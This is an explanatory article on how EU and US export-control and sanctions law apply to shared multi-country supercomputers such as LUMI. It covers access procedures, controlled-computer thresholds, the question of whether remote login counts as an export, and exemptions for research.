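# Export controls and dual-use screening for users of shared multi-country supercomputers

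## Shared supercomputers and the rules that bind them

A supercomputer has thousands of processors that work on one problem at the same time. Researchers use one when a calculation, such as a climate model or the training of a large neural network, is too large for their own university's equipment. The biggest supercomputers cost hundreds of millions of euros, and European governments have often bought them together and divided the computing time. A shared supercomputer is a publicly funded supercomputer whose computing time goes to researchers from several countries.

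Export control law restricts the movement of militarily useful goods, software and knowledge across borders. It developed around physical shipments, so it fits shared supercomputers badly. The machine stays in one place while users in a dozen countries log in over the internet and download results that the computing centre's staff may never see. Yet the hardware can fall under export control lists, some of the work done on it is relevant to weapons, and sanctions forbid the operator to serve certain people. The centre therefore has to decide whom to admit, which projects to refuse and how to check, without shutting out the foreign colleagues for whom governments bought the machine.

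### Who owns the machine and who gets the time

The main buyer in Europe is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a legal and funding body in which the European Union and participating countries pool their money. EuroHPC JU (2026) reported that it had bought twelve supercomputers by June 2026. One example is LUMI, a Cray EX machine from the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. It is in Kajaani, Finland, in a data centre of CSC – IT Center for Science, the Finnish national computing centre. According to LUMI, eleven countries form the consortium behind it: the five Nordic states (Sweden, Norway, Iceland, Finland and Denmark), Estonia, Poland, Switzerland, Belgium, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic.

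*EuroHPC JU systems access policies and procedures* (Axner, 2021), a briefing for Swedish users, explains that the Joint Undertaking owns or co-owns every machine it acquires and entrusts the running of each one to a hosting entity. The hosting entity is a computing centre and is subject to the law of the country where it is located. LUMI's hosting entity is CSC, which is subject to Finnish law.

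Computing time on LUMI is divided in proportion to funding. CSC put the machine's total budget at over 202 million euros, half from the EU and half from the consortium countries. The Joint Undertaking allocates half the computing time, and the countries divide the other half according to what each paid. Each country treats its share as an extension of its national resources, as LUMI's *Resource allocation* describes it. Sweden's share was only 3.5 per cent, but it came to about 20 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second), which Axner noted was more than Sweden's own new machine, Dardel, could deliver. LUMI-AI, the next machine at Kajaani, divides time the same way among a smaller group of countries. Norway is paying 20.4 million euros for just over 3 per cent of it, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer*. The Union's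 share is lower on smaller EuroHPC machines, starting at 35 per cent, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*.

Researchers can get access to LUMI through twelve channels, one for EuroHPC and one for each consortium country, and each country admits researchers under its own policies. This matters for screening because CSC must answer to the Finnish authorities for all users, even though it did not select most of them.

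### From proposal to account

Researchers apply for time from the European half through calls for proposals, which differ mainly in size. Under the 2026 terms listed by IT4Innovations, the Czech supercomputing centre, Benchmark Access gives three months to test how a program runs, with a decision within three weeks. Regular Access gives a year for a full research project, and decisions take up to four months. Extreme Scale Access, for the most demanding projects, also lasts a year, but decisions can take six months. A separate route for AI projects in science gives six months, with a decision within a month of the deadline.

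Eligibility depends on where the lead applicant works. This is the principal investigator (PI), who leads the project and answers for its members. Under the rules in LUMI's *Get Started*, the PI's organisation must be in an EU member state or in a country associated with certain EU funding programmes, and the PI must hold an employment contract there that runs at least three months past the end of the project's computing time. Citizenship is not among these conditions, so an Iranian or Chinese national with a post at a Danish university can meet them on the same terms as a Dane.

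Independent experts then review the proposals. PRACE, an older association of computing centres, ran this review for EuroHPC JU until the end of 2022, and EuroHPC JU now runs it itself. A successful project receives an allocation, which is computing time granted for a fixed period. On LUMI, an allocation consists of hours on graphics processors (the chips that do most AI work), hours on ordinary processors, and storage. Access is free for open research, but in return users must acknowledge the machine in their publications and file a report at the end.

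Companies can also buy computing time. Axner's briefing put the ceiling for commercial use at 20 per cent of the Union's share and listed two conditions that closely resemble export controls: the applications must be civilian, and users from countries under an EU embargo are excluded.

After receiving an allocation, the PI sets up a project and adds members, who get accounts and log in remotely. Members may include doctoral students or collaborators at another institution whom the reviewers never considered. The law applies to these people as well as to the project. Under LUMI's export terms (LUMI, 2026), anyone who applies for resources, creates a project, adds a member or uses the service confirms by doing so that the use breaks no export-control or sanctions rule.

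### Why the machine is a controlled item

A dual-use item is a good, a piece of software or a technology with both civil and military uses, whose export may need a licence. The EU keeps its list of such items in Annex I of its dual-use regulation, and computers have a category of their own. In the version of November 2025, the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) covered any digital computer with an "adjusted peak performance" above 70 weighted teraflops. The calculation goes like this. For each processor, take the number of 64-bit additions and multiplications it can perform per cycle and divide by the length of the cycle, which gives a rate R. Multiply by a weight W, which is 0.9 for vector processors (those with built-in instructions for whole arrays of numbers) and 0.3 for all others. Then add up:

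APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

With the lower weight, a computer reaches the threshold at about 233 teraflops of ordinary peak speed. JUPITER, the EuroHPC machine at Jülich in Germany, has a peak of 1,226 petaflops according to EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers*, about five thousand times as much.

A supercomputer's headline speed does not settle its legal status. The notes to the formula count together only processors that share memory through hardware, not those joined by a local network or by software. Because a modern supercomputer consists of thousands of separate units, called nodes, connected by a network, much depends on the computing power within each node. The formula also gives a score of zero to any chip that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic, however fast it is, even though much AI work uses shorter, less precise numbers.

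The list has since grown. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records a new entry, 4A507, for computers that contain certain listed chips, whatever their combined score. Another new entry, 4A506, covers quantum computers, starting at 34 working qubits if the error rate is low enough. This matters for shared facilities because EuroHPC JU has bought six quantum computers. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) reports that a further revision took effect on 20 November 2026. The additions include advanced computing chips and assemblies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

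American law instead measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 8,000, and so does one that performs 500 trillion 16-bit operations. The low-precision arithmetic that scores nothing under the European formula therefore counts in full under TPP.

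It is disputed whether someone who logs in to a supercomputer from another country receives an export. LUMI users do not need to resolve this, because the LUMI terms treat both the hardware and the services it produces as dual-use items.

### Why some of the work is controlled too

The LUMI terms also warn that results, and even the expertise gained in producing them, can be dual-use items. This probably affects more researchers than the hardware's status does, because researchers share their results across borders. NAISS (2026), Sweden's national supercomputing organisation, names the fields where its users are most likely to encounter items on the dual-use list: nuclear and materials science, electronics, computer systems, telecommunications and information security, and aerospace and propulsion.

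The oldest worry is weapons physics, because simulation can replace part of the testing of a warhead or missile. In March 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of export controls, blacklisted 80 organisations. Its announcement, *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), gave as aims keeping China from acquiring exascale computing (a billion billion operations per second) for military purposes and holding back its hypersonic weapons.

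Propulsion research is harder to classify as civilian or military because the same equations describe airflow through a compressor in an airliner and in a fighter. The November 2026 revision of the EU list added technology for developing axial compressors for gas turbine engines, which engineering groups with large computing allocations routinely study.

Software for cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes, can itself be a controlled item. Annex I covers equipment designed to defeat cryptographic mechanisms to recover keys, passwords or plain text, and software that performs or simulates the same functions. A research group that writes such a program and sends it to a partner outside the EU may be exporting a listed item, even if the purpose is to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

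AI training, the newest case, produces model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Weights can be copied as a file, so they are easier to move across a border than almost anything else on a control list. NAISS warns its users, in its section on American law, that export restrictions may apply to weights, training data and fine-tuning workflows.

Much research needs no licence. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), a guide for universities and research institutes, gives three reasons: the subject is unrelated to any listed item, the work does not concern the specific knowledge that gives a listed item its controlled performance, or an exemption applies. One exemption is for basic scientific research, which means work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical aim. Another is for information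 in the public domain, which anyone may pass on without restriction. This second exemption covers a published paper but may not cover the unpublished code behind it, and the definition of technical data has included algorithms since the 2025 amendments. The exemption for basic research is the harder of the two to apply on a supercomputer, where a single project can range from the physics of turbulence to the shape of a particular blade.

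### European dual-use law

NAISS sorts the rules it works under into dual-use law, sanctions, and the American restrictions that come with its suppliers' contracts. Any operator of a shared supercomputer in Europe faces much the same three kinds of rules.

The core of dual-use law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which covers exports, brokering, technical assistance, transit and transfer. It replaced a 2009 regulation after four years of negotiation, according to Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters Into Force*. The regulation applies directly in every member state, but national authorities grant the licences and enforce the rules. These authorities are the export control unit of the Ministry for Foreign Affairs in Finland, the Inspectorate of Strategic Products in Sweden, and the federal office known as BAFA in Germany.

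Most cases begin with Annex I. It has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, from nuclear materials to aerospace and propulsion. Each category has five parts, A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. The code 4A003 therefore means equipment in the computer category, and 4E001 means the knowledge needed to develop, produce or use such equipment. Most entries come from international agreements between supplier countries, the broadest of which is the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia, a member, has used its veto to block updates there since 2022. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains that the Commission responded by adding blocked items itself, with codes in a new "500" series. The entry for quantum computers is one of these.

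An export, for this purpose, includes sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU's customs territory, making it available in electronic form to people there, and reading technology out to them over the telephone. The exporter is whoever decides to transmit the material or make it available. For research results, that will usually be the researcher or the university, so the centre that supplied the processor hours may have no part in any offence and may well not know about it.

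Listed items can mostly move freely within the EU, and only the especially sensitive ones in Annex IV need a licence. But Iceland, Norway and Switzerland belong to the LUMI consortium and are outside the EU, so results sent from Kajaani to Oslo or Zürich leave the customs territory. This would be a daily problem without an exception for certain friendly countries, which NAISS lists as Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

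Being off the list is no guarantee either. A catch-all control requires a licence for unlisted items because of what someone means to do with them. The terms to know here are end use, what the recipient will use an exported item for, and end user, the person or organisation that finally receives it. Under Article 4 of the regulation, the exporter of an unlisted item needs a licence once the national authority has given notice that the item is or may be meant for

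- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone has already exported illegally.

An exporter who knows of such a use without being told by the authority must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. This provision makes a project's purpose legally relevant to a computing centre even when nothing about the project appears in Annex I. But it depends heavily on what the centre knows, and a centre that reads only a scientific abstract knows little about the project's purpose.

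Article 9 also lets member states control unlisted items on grounds of public security or human rights, and Article 10 lets them require licences for items on another member state's national list. The Commission publishes a compilation of these lists, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Finland and Sweden are among the countries with their own lists for emerging technologies.

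Technical assistance means help, training or services connected with a dual-use item, including advice and the passing on of working skills, whether in person, by telephone or online. The law can control it even when no goods move. Article 8 requires a licence for assistance with listed items when the authority has told the provider that the items are or may be intended for one of the uses in Article 4, and a provider who already knows of such an intended use must report it. The control also covers help given inside the EU to a resident of a non-EU country who is visiting temporarily, such as a visiting researcher. Computing centres give users a great deal of help. For example, specialists from the EPICURE project speed up EuroHPC users' code and adapt it to run on more processors, free of charge. This help is nearly always harmless, but it could need a licence for some combinations of code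 and end user, and the support engineer may be the only person at the centre who has read the program.

The Commission is now evaluating the whole regulation and has opened a public consultation on it.

### Sanctions

Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with named people, organisations or countries. Export control starts with the item and its use, whereas a sanction can bar someone regardless of their project. For example, a person on a sanctions list cannot have an account on LUMI, even to study bird migration.

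The LUMI terms single out two EU regulations on Russia from 2014, which the EU has amended many times since. NAISS counted some 40 sets of EU sanctions in May 2026. Some target countries and others target organisations or themes, and Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea are among those under comprehensive measures. The lists change often. The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 the EU placed 15 more Russian entities under tighter limits on dual-use goods and removed one. Restricted-party screening, which means checking the names of people and organisations against such lists, can therefore be out of date by the end of a one-year allocation if it is done only when the account opens.

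Affiliations are harder to screen than names. NAISS applies the ban to people affiliated with a sanctioned organisation as well as to people who are listed themselves, and it notes that sanctioned organisations include research institutions in some countries. If a physicist with a post in Stockholm also holds an honorary one at a listed institute abroad, a search for her name would not reveal the problem.

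### American rules

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports of dual-use items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces them. The rules still apply to American goods once they are abroad, and they also cover some goods made elsewhere. For example, a Federal Register (2025) notice blacklisted several chip companies and, for two of them, extended the licence requirement to certain foreign-produced items. Suppliers also write American terms into their contracts for hardware and software, and operators pass those terms on to European users.

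US export controls have mainly targeted advanced computing in China since October 2022. The series of rules on advanced chips began on the 7th of that month (Federal Register, 2025). Several of these controls rely on country groups listed at the back of the regulations. Country Group D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China's inclusion is the biggest practical difference between the American and European rules for a shared machine. The NAISS document does not list China among the countries under comprehensive EU sanctions, but lists it first among those affected by American restrictions.

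American law also covers "deemed exports", a concept that European law lacks in that form. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A conversation in a Tennessee laboratory can therefore count as an export to China. The European rule on technical assistance to temporary visitors comes close, but it depends on where the visitor lives and on a dangerous end use, regardless of citizenship. NAISS tells its users that its restrictions typically depend on what a person does, whom they work for and where they are at the time, rather than on citizenship.

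Operators and governments use four approaches to screening under these rules. Some centres, including LUMI, rely on each user to declare that the work and the people involved break no rules. Others refuse or restrict accounts based on nationality. A third approach is to judge each project by its purpose and the possible uses of its results. Since November 2026, a US rule has based its licence requirement on how much AI computing a data centre supplies to foreign-controlled entities.

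## Whether using a supercomputer from another country is an export

When a chemist in Oslo logs in to LUMI, no hardware crosses a border, but other things may, and the law treats them differently. Much of the disagreement between computing centres seems to come from treating a login as a single event. The issue is easier to understand if one separates computing time, software, technical data and the results the user sends home.

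Computing time is the use of processors for a number of hours, and it gives the user nothing to keep. Software means the programs stored on the machine, which a user may run there or copy to a computer at home. Technical data is information on how to develop, produce or operate a product, such as an unpublished manual or a design drawing. Results are the files that the user's own calculations produce. Most results concern things that are not on any control list, such as rainfall or proteins. But a file with the full geometry of a listed turbine part is also technical data, subject to the same rules as a design drawing.

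European export controls usually cover only some of the technical data about a listed item. The European Commission's guide for research institutes gives the example of chips that turn analogue signals into digital ones, which are on the EU list if they combine a resolution of at least 16 bits with more than 65 million samples a second. A document that explains how to reach the sampling rate, but not the resolution, is not controlled. Nor are plain performance figures or block diagrams without detailed data. By this reasoning, a graph of a compressor's efficiency is probably not controlled, but the blade coordinates behind it may be. Nuclear technology is the exception, where controls cover information "directly associated" with any listed item.

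### The American answer

In an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the regulations to one inquirer's facts, BIS (2009) concluded that providing computing capacity is not in itself subject to the EAR. The inquiry, received in October 2008, concerned companies that had begun to let customers run programs on large groups of networked computers but could not see what the customers ran. The provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", so there is no export.

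BIS looked separately at anything the provider sends with the service. Sending a connection program is an export if the program is subject to the EAR, which publicly available programs are not. Unpublished manuals and consulting on how to use the system count as technology, which the EAR also cover. So a support engineer who emails an unpublished tuning guide to a user abroad may create an export problem, even though providing the computing time did not.

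BIS had more difficulty deciding who exports the results. Under the EAR, an exporter is a person in the United States with the authority to decide that an item leaves the country. BIS reasoned that the user is the main party to the transaction, because the user gains most from sending the results home, but that a user outside the United States cannot be the exporter. The provider is not the exporter either, unless it acts as the user's agent. If the results contain controlled technology, it is therefore unclear who, if anyone, has to apply for a licence.

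Practising lawyers noticed the oddity. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) concluded that BIS had made the user responsible for compliance instead of the provider. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), written after BIS issued another opinion on cloud computing, also took the 2009 letter to mean that only the customer could be the exporter. It found this hard to reconcile with normal export concepts.

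BIS also told the inquirer that a provider need not ask about a customer's nationality, because the service is outside the EAR. An American centre can therefore give a remote user processor time without asking about citizenship, but the deemed-export rule requires it to ask before showing the same person controlled source code in its own offices.

The 2009 opinion did not settle what happens when the user runs the provider's software instead of his own. BIS received that question in September 2014 from someone interested in online shops where customers use a program on the provider's server and never download it. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to a server in the United States and gets processed data back, while the program stays on the server. BIS applied this even to encryption software that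 would otherwise raise a licensing question for some foreign government users. It added that an export of technology might still take place. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing for software vendors, thought the opinion completed the explanation of how vendors could serve customers abroad without an export licence.

Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected that the foreign user uses the program exactly as if it were on his own hard drive. If export controls exist to deny a capability, it is odd that the capability can be rented. One reply, which BIS did not spell out, is that a remote user cannot take the program apart, alter it, pass it on or keep it after the account closes. These limits matter for software whose value lies in its code, but much less when the value lies in the answers it gives.

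The two opinions give a research centre less protection than they give a cloud company. BIS warned that any difference from the facts it was given might change the obligations, and several of those facts are different for a supercomputer.

A separate American rule covers services as well as goods, and BIS held that computing capacity is a service under this rule. As the rule stood in 2009, a US person needed a licence for any service that the person knew would directly assist chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability. A centre that has a scientific proposal on file, and whose support staff may have worked on the code, will find it harder to claim that it did not know than the cloud company in the 2008 inquiry, which could not see its customers' work.

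The terms under which a supercomputer was exported may also restrict who can use it. Suppliers could ship some powerful computers abroad under License Exception APP, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access, either in person or over a network. BIS waived the access condition for cloud services because nobody could tell which of many systems a customer was using at a given moment. A supercomputer is one identified machine, and its scheduling software records which nodes ran each job, so the waiver would probably not have helped a centre that received its machine under that exception.

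Running a program remotely can also involve downloading some of its code. The National Law Review warned that some online platforms load code into the memory of the user's computer to make the service faster, perhaps without the user noticing, and that this is a transmission of software under the EAR. Web portals and remote graphics tools on a supercomputer could also load code this way.

BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if the party doing so knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to entities with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The licence requirement applies to the chips, so computing time is still not an export in itself. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote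 Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) therefore describes the older exemption as materially narrower but not entirely overturned.

### Stricter readings in Sweden and Germany

SNIC, which coordinated Sweden's national computing resources before NAISS, took nearly the opposite view. It told users that using its computers over a network from outside the EU "is considered an export", for which they might need a permit. It counted the European Economic Area and Switzerland as inside. Every researcher had to answer four questions:

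- whether the outcome of the research could be a dual-use item;
- whether they would use the machine from outside the EU;
- whether they would use software with export restrictions;
- whether they had ever resided in Iran.

Anyone who answered "yes" or "not sure" had to consult their own institution's export-control contact before starting. A Swedish professor who left Tehran as a child would have to answer "yes" to the question about Iran, although where she once lived doesn't affect whether anything leaves Sweden today. SNIC based its statement on the 2009 dual-use regulation, which has since been replaced, and NAISS has its own 2026 terms. The SNIC text is still useful because it states most plainly the theory that the login itself is the export.

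German centres have reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. *Export Control*, the user guidance from GWDG, the computing centre in Göttingen, treats supercomputers as dual-use goods. It concludes that their export, and any "technical assistance" through their use, fall in principle under German foreign trade law and Regulation 2021/821. GWDG says only that access may be prohibited or need a licence if the use is specifically related to military use.

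FAU's *Export Control & HPC* (2024), a set of slides for project leaders at the university in Erlangen and Nuremberg, follows the same theory and goes further in places. It says that technical support for supercomputer users may need an export licence if the user is not an EU citizen. It also treats use from any non-EU country as notifiable and gives Norway and Switzerland as examples, although SNIC had treated both countries as safe. FAU admitted that it had no checking procedure designed for supercomputers, and reminded project leaders of fines of up to 500,000 euros and prison sentences of up to five years. Such penalties could lead a university to prefer a reading that is too strict over one that is too loose.

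The choice between the Swedish and German theories determines whether harmless use of a supercomputer needs an authorisation. Exporting a listed item from the EU always requires an authorisation of some kind, even for a harmless purpose. Technical assistance requires one only when there is a link to weapons or to a military use in an embargoed country. A botanist in Brazil who wants to analyse leaf shapes therefore needs an export authorisation if SNIC was right that a login exports the machine's capability, but not under GWDG's theory.

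### What the EU definitions support

The definition of export in Regulation 2021/821, which the European Commission reproduces in its guide, has one part for goods and another for software and technology. Goods are exported when they go through a customs procedure for leaving the EU, and a supercomputer that stays in Finland does not go through one. Computing time is neither software nor technology, so the second part, which covers electronic transmission and "making available", does not clearly support SNIC's sentence either. Nor does the hardware's presence on the control list. If a factory in Munich uses a listed machine tool to make a part for a customer in Brazil, it exports the part and perhaps some drawings, but not the tool.

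For software, though, European law seems stricter than American law. The phrase "making available" does not obviously require a download. If a centre installs a listed program in a directory that a user in Brazil can reach, the centre has arguably made it available to her, and so exported it, before she copies or runs it. BIS reached the opposite result in 2014 by asking whether software travelled to the user. A European authority could ask whether the user could access it, which is a much easier test to meet. One could fairly argue that a program users can run but not copy is available only as a service, and the regulation's definition does not settle the point.

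Official guidance on cloud computing helps only a little. The European Commission advises research organisations to pay particular attention to classifying software and technology that they could make available abroad through a cloud service, and to consider end-to-end encryption when storing them there. This advice covers what people put on a server but does not address the server's computing capacity.

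The Commission's most relevant guidance on remote logins concerns employees who travel. A researcher who opens controlled technology or software on her own employer's server while abroad generally has to apply for a licence before the trip, although some member states instead consider whether anyone other than the employee gains access. This suggests that the Commission regards remote access to controlled files as an export, but the guidance applies only if there are controlled files to open. It is also non-binding, and because member states differ, a Finnish and a German centre could get different answers about the same login.

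GWDG's theory has firmer support in the text. Although running a job unattended does not resemble teaching or advice, the usual forms of technical assistance, the Commission's description also includes "any other technical service" where weapons or military uses are involved. Running someone's calculation is a technical service in ordinary language, and BIS likewise accepted that computing capacity is a service. Access can therefore reasonably be treated as possible technical assistance, but the dual-use regulation requires no licence on that ground for a plainly civil project. A centre that still restricts the user has to rely on sanctions law, contract terms or its own caution.

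Sanctions law may well be the reason. The Commission notes that teaching third-country nationals inside the EU may count as technical assistance under sanctions regulations, even though export controls usually do not cover it.

### A collaborator in Tehran

Suppose a climate scientist at a university in Tehran joins an international project. She first logs in from home and runs an open-source climate model. Later she downloads a code-breaking program that is on both US and European control lists.

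If the machine is in the United States, the climate run is not an export under the EAR. The regulations don't cover computing time, and they don't cover the model because anyone can obtain it. The user may still be unable to get an account, because American sanctions on Iran cover services as well as goods. BIS noted in its 2009 opinion that services to some destinations or persons may need a licence from the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the part of the Treasury that administers sanctions. The centre would have to obtain that licence or find an exemption first.

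The download is an export of software to Iran, and the centre would need an export licence as well as permission under the sanctions. If she only ran the program on the American server, no software would be exported under the reasoning of the 2014 opinion, but the Treasury's rules would still be an obstacle. Commercial software licences can also rule out remote use. The academic licence for the engineering simulation software Ansys, which FAU quotes in its slides, forbids use within any country under a US embargo, including through a private network connection, so a researcher in Tehran would breach it even without downloading the software.

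If the machine is in Germany or Finland, the dual-use regulation again does not restrict the climate run, as long as neither the code nor the results match an entry in Annex I and nobody has reason to suspect a weapons purpose. If the model does match an entry, the public-domain exemption is available. According to the European Commission, a model stays in the public domain even if users must register or pay, as long as anyone may do so. Additions that the project team plans to release next month are not yet exempt, because a plan to publish is not enough. The centre must also check the scientist and her university against the EU's sanctions lists.

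Operators are stricter than the regulation at this stage. Under SNIC's old questions, a user who said she was working from outside the EU would have had to see an export-control officer before she ran her first job. GWDG would give her limited access if the project leader had classed the project as civil.

Her download of the code-breaking program is an export under all the European readings. The EU's general authorisation for friendly countries does not cover Iran, so the exporter needs an individual licence. Who the exporter is depends on who decided to make the program available. If the centre installed it for all users, the exporter is probably the centre. If the principal investigator put it in the project's folder and then added her to the project, the exporter is probably the investigator or the investigator's university. On the wider reading of "making available", the offence could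 be complete when she gains access to the folder, before she has opened it.

The result would differ again if she flew in and worked at a terminal on campus. According to the European Commission, giving a visiting researcher access to controlled technology inside the EU is not an export, but her taking it home is. In the United States, showing her the program's source code on campus would already be a deemed export to Iran if she were an Iranian citizen.

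## The case for open access with user declarations

The Tehran example depends on facts that a computing centre rarely has, such as what a program does and who decided to put it in a shared folder. One option is to leave the judgement to the people who know them. The centre admits projects on their scientific merit and has every user sign an undertaking to obey export-control and sanctions law. It steps in only when it has reason to suspect a breach.

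LUMI and NAISS both rely mainly on user declarations. American centres use signed undertakings too, although not always as their main safeguard. Under OLCF's *PI Agreement* (2024), which covers the supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, principal investigators certify that they have reviewed the export-control requirements and agree to comply with them. The *End User Agreement* of NSF NCAR, an American atmospheric research centre, is shorter still and covers export control in the same sentence as other laws, local policies and verbal instructions from staff.

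### Why trust the researchers

LUMI (2026) requires users to make their results public unless a contract provides otherwise, and the general terms of NAISS (2026) are similar. If anyone will be able to read the findings in a year or two, denying one researcher an account protects very little. This argument for open access is weaker for what a paper leaves out, such as working code and the skill a user gains by running it.

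Researchers are also better placed than a computing centre to recognise a problem. The European Commission advises that researchers are best suited to classify their own work, with help from trained administrative staff, and that project leaders are typically responsible for spotting sensitive projects. The centre's staff see an abstract and an e-mail address, whereas the project leader usually knows the people involved. SDSC's *Cosmos AUP* (2025), the terms for a machine at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, relies on this knowledge. It allows principal investigators to admit people with whom they have a personal, academic or professional relationship, or whose supervisor they know. A matching institutional e-mail address can also be enough.

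Universities know their staff, but they do not all know export-control law, and the Commission found that their experience with compliance "varies significantly". A computing centre that relies on home institutions therefore depends on uneven expertise. In Sweden, the export-control contacts that SNIC listed for researchers in 2021 worked in the property department at Karolinska Institutet and Stockholm University, and in research support at the Royal Institute of Technology.

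The rest of the case is legal. Both American and European law exempt much open research from export control, so a centre that screens every user spends most of its effort on exempt work. The exemptions vary considerably in scope.

### The American exemption

American policy goes back to a Cold War dispute over whether the Soviet bloc was getting military technology from American universities. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded that a significant transfer of technology had taken place, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to it. The Reagan White House accepted much of this reasoning in its *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as NSDD-189.

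The directive defines fundamental research as scientific and engineering work, whether basic or applied, whose findings researchers would normally publish and pass on freely to their colleagues. The results of this research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must impose it by classifying the information. The funding agency must consider whether classification is needed before it awards a grant, and review the grant periodically afterwards. The policy appeals to scientists because it is clear. Research is either classified or open, and officials cannot easily add a category in between.

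However, NSDD-189 covers only federally funded research, and it allows restrictions that American statutes provide for, which leaves room for export-control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the period, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole the administration could use to reassert control.

Later governments have nonetheless kept the policy. Rice (2001), then national security adviser, confirmed in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189* that it remained in effect. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2010) described two nearly identical Defense Department memoranda, from 2008 and 2010, that reinforced it. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (March 2026) still treated the directive as current, but found its premise under pressure because of concern about China.

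Much of that pressure now comes through research funding. According to the University of South Alabama's *Research Security*, the National Science Foundation announced on 8 July 2026 that it would ban the use of its funds for collaboration with organisations on US restricted-party lists. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had told 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funds. Funding rules can therefore make a project impossible to carry out with a particular partner even when export controls do not apply to it.

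The binding rule is section 734.8 of the EAR, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2025). Technology or software from fundamental research is not subject to the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* adds that this holds even if no journal ever accepts the work. A Chinese doctoral student on an American team can therefore see its unpublished simulation results without a deemed-export licence, as long as the team is free to publish them.

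The exclusion covers the results of the research but not all of its inputs. If an engine maker lends the team confidential blade drawings for a simulation, the drawings remain subject to export controls. This matters on a supercomputer, where an input file may be more sensitive than the output.

Researchers also lose the exclusion if they accept restrictions on publication. A sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, but may not hold a general veto. Any results the team decides to keep private come under the EAR if they are otherwise within its scope.

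Restrictions on people can have the same effect. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) in California tells its researchers that the exclusion applies only if they have accepted no citizenship-based limits on who may join the team. This supports open access, because a project that adopts a nationality rule to stay within the law could lose the exclusion it relies on. But the LBNL guidance concerns restrictions that a project accepts, and it is less clear whether a computing centre's own rule on accounts would count.

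The exclusion applies to technology and software, not to goods, so an intention to publish gives no exemption from BIS's November 2026 rule on chips for data centres. That rule depends on how much computing the data centre supplies and to whom.

### The narrower European exemptions

The EU dual-use regulation exempts basic scientific research but not applied research, and a project that a funding agency calls basic may not qualify. For borderline cases, the European Commission suggests looking at technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale of how close a technology is to use. Results from levels 1 and 2 generally count as basic, levels 3 and 4 need a case-by-case decision, and anything above 4 does not qualify. Industry funding is a warning sign, particularly if the company can review papers before publication or keep the results to itself for a time.

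Maraging steel is a very strong alloy used in missiles and uranium centrifuges. A simulation of how cracks begin in metals would probably be basic research. But a group that develops a new way to produce the steel at the strength on the control list may need a licence to send the method abroad, unless the work is still at the stage of fundamental principles.

According to the Commission, the exemption applies to the actual output of research, not to the intention to produce it. A PI who signs a declaration when the project begins is therefore making a promise about results that do not exist yet. The Commission recommends further checks during the project and at its end, which a one-time declaration does not include.

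Software is less protected from export controls in Europe than in the United States. The European exemption for basic research covers only technology, so a listed program written purely for basic research remains controlled unless another exemption applies. The usual one is for software already in the public domain, and software that is only planned for publication does not qualify. Releasing the program can itself be an unlicensed export.

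The same problem can arise with papers. In one of the Commission's examples, a researcher wants to send an American journal an article containing controlled technology for signal analysers. The EU's general authorisation for exports to friendly countries covers the United States, but the researcher cannot use it because she knows the journal will make the article available worldwide. She may have to remove the controlled passages, limit access to them or apply for a licence.

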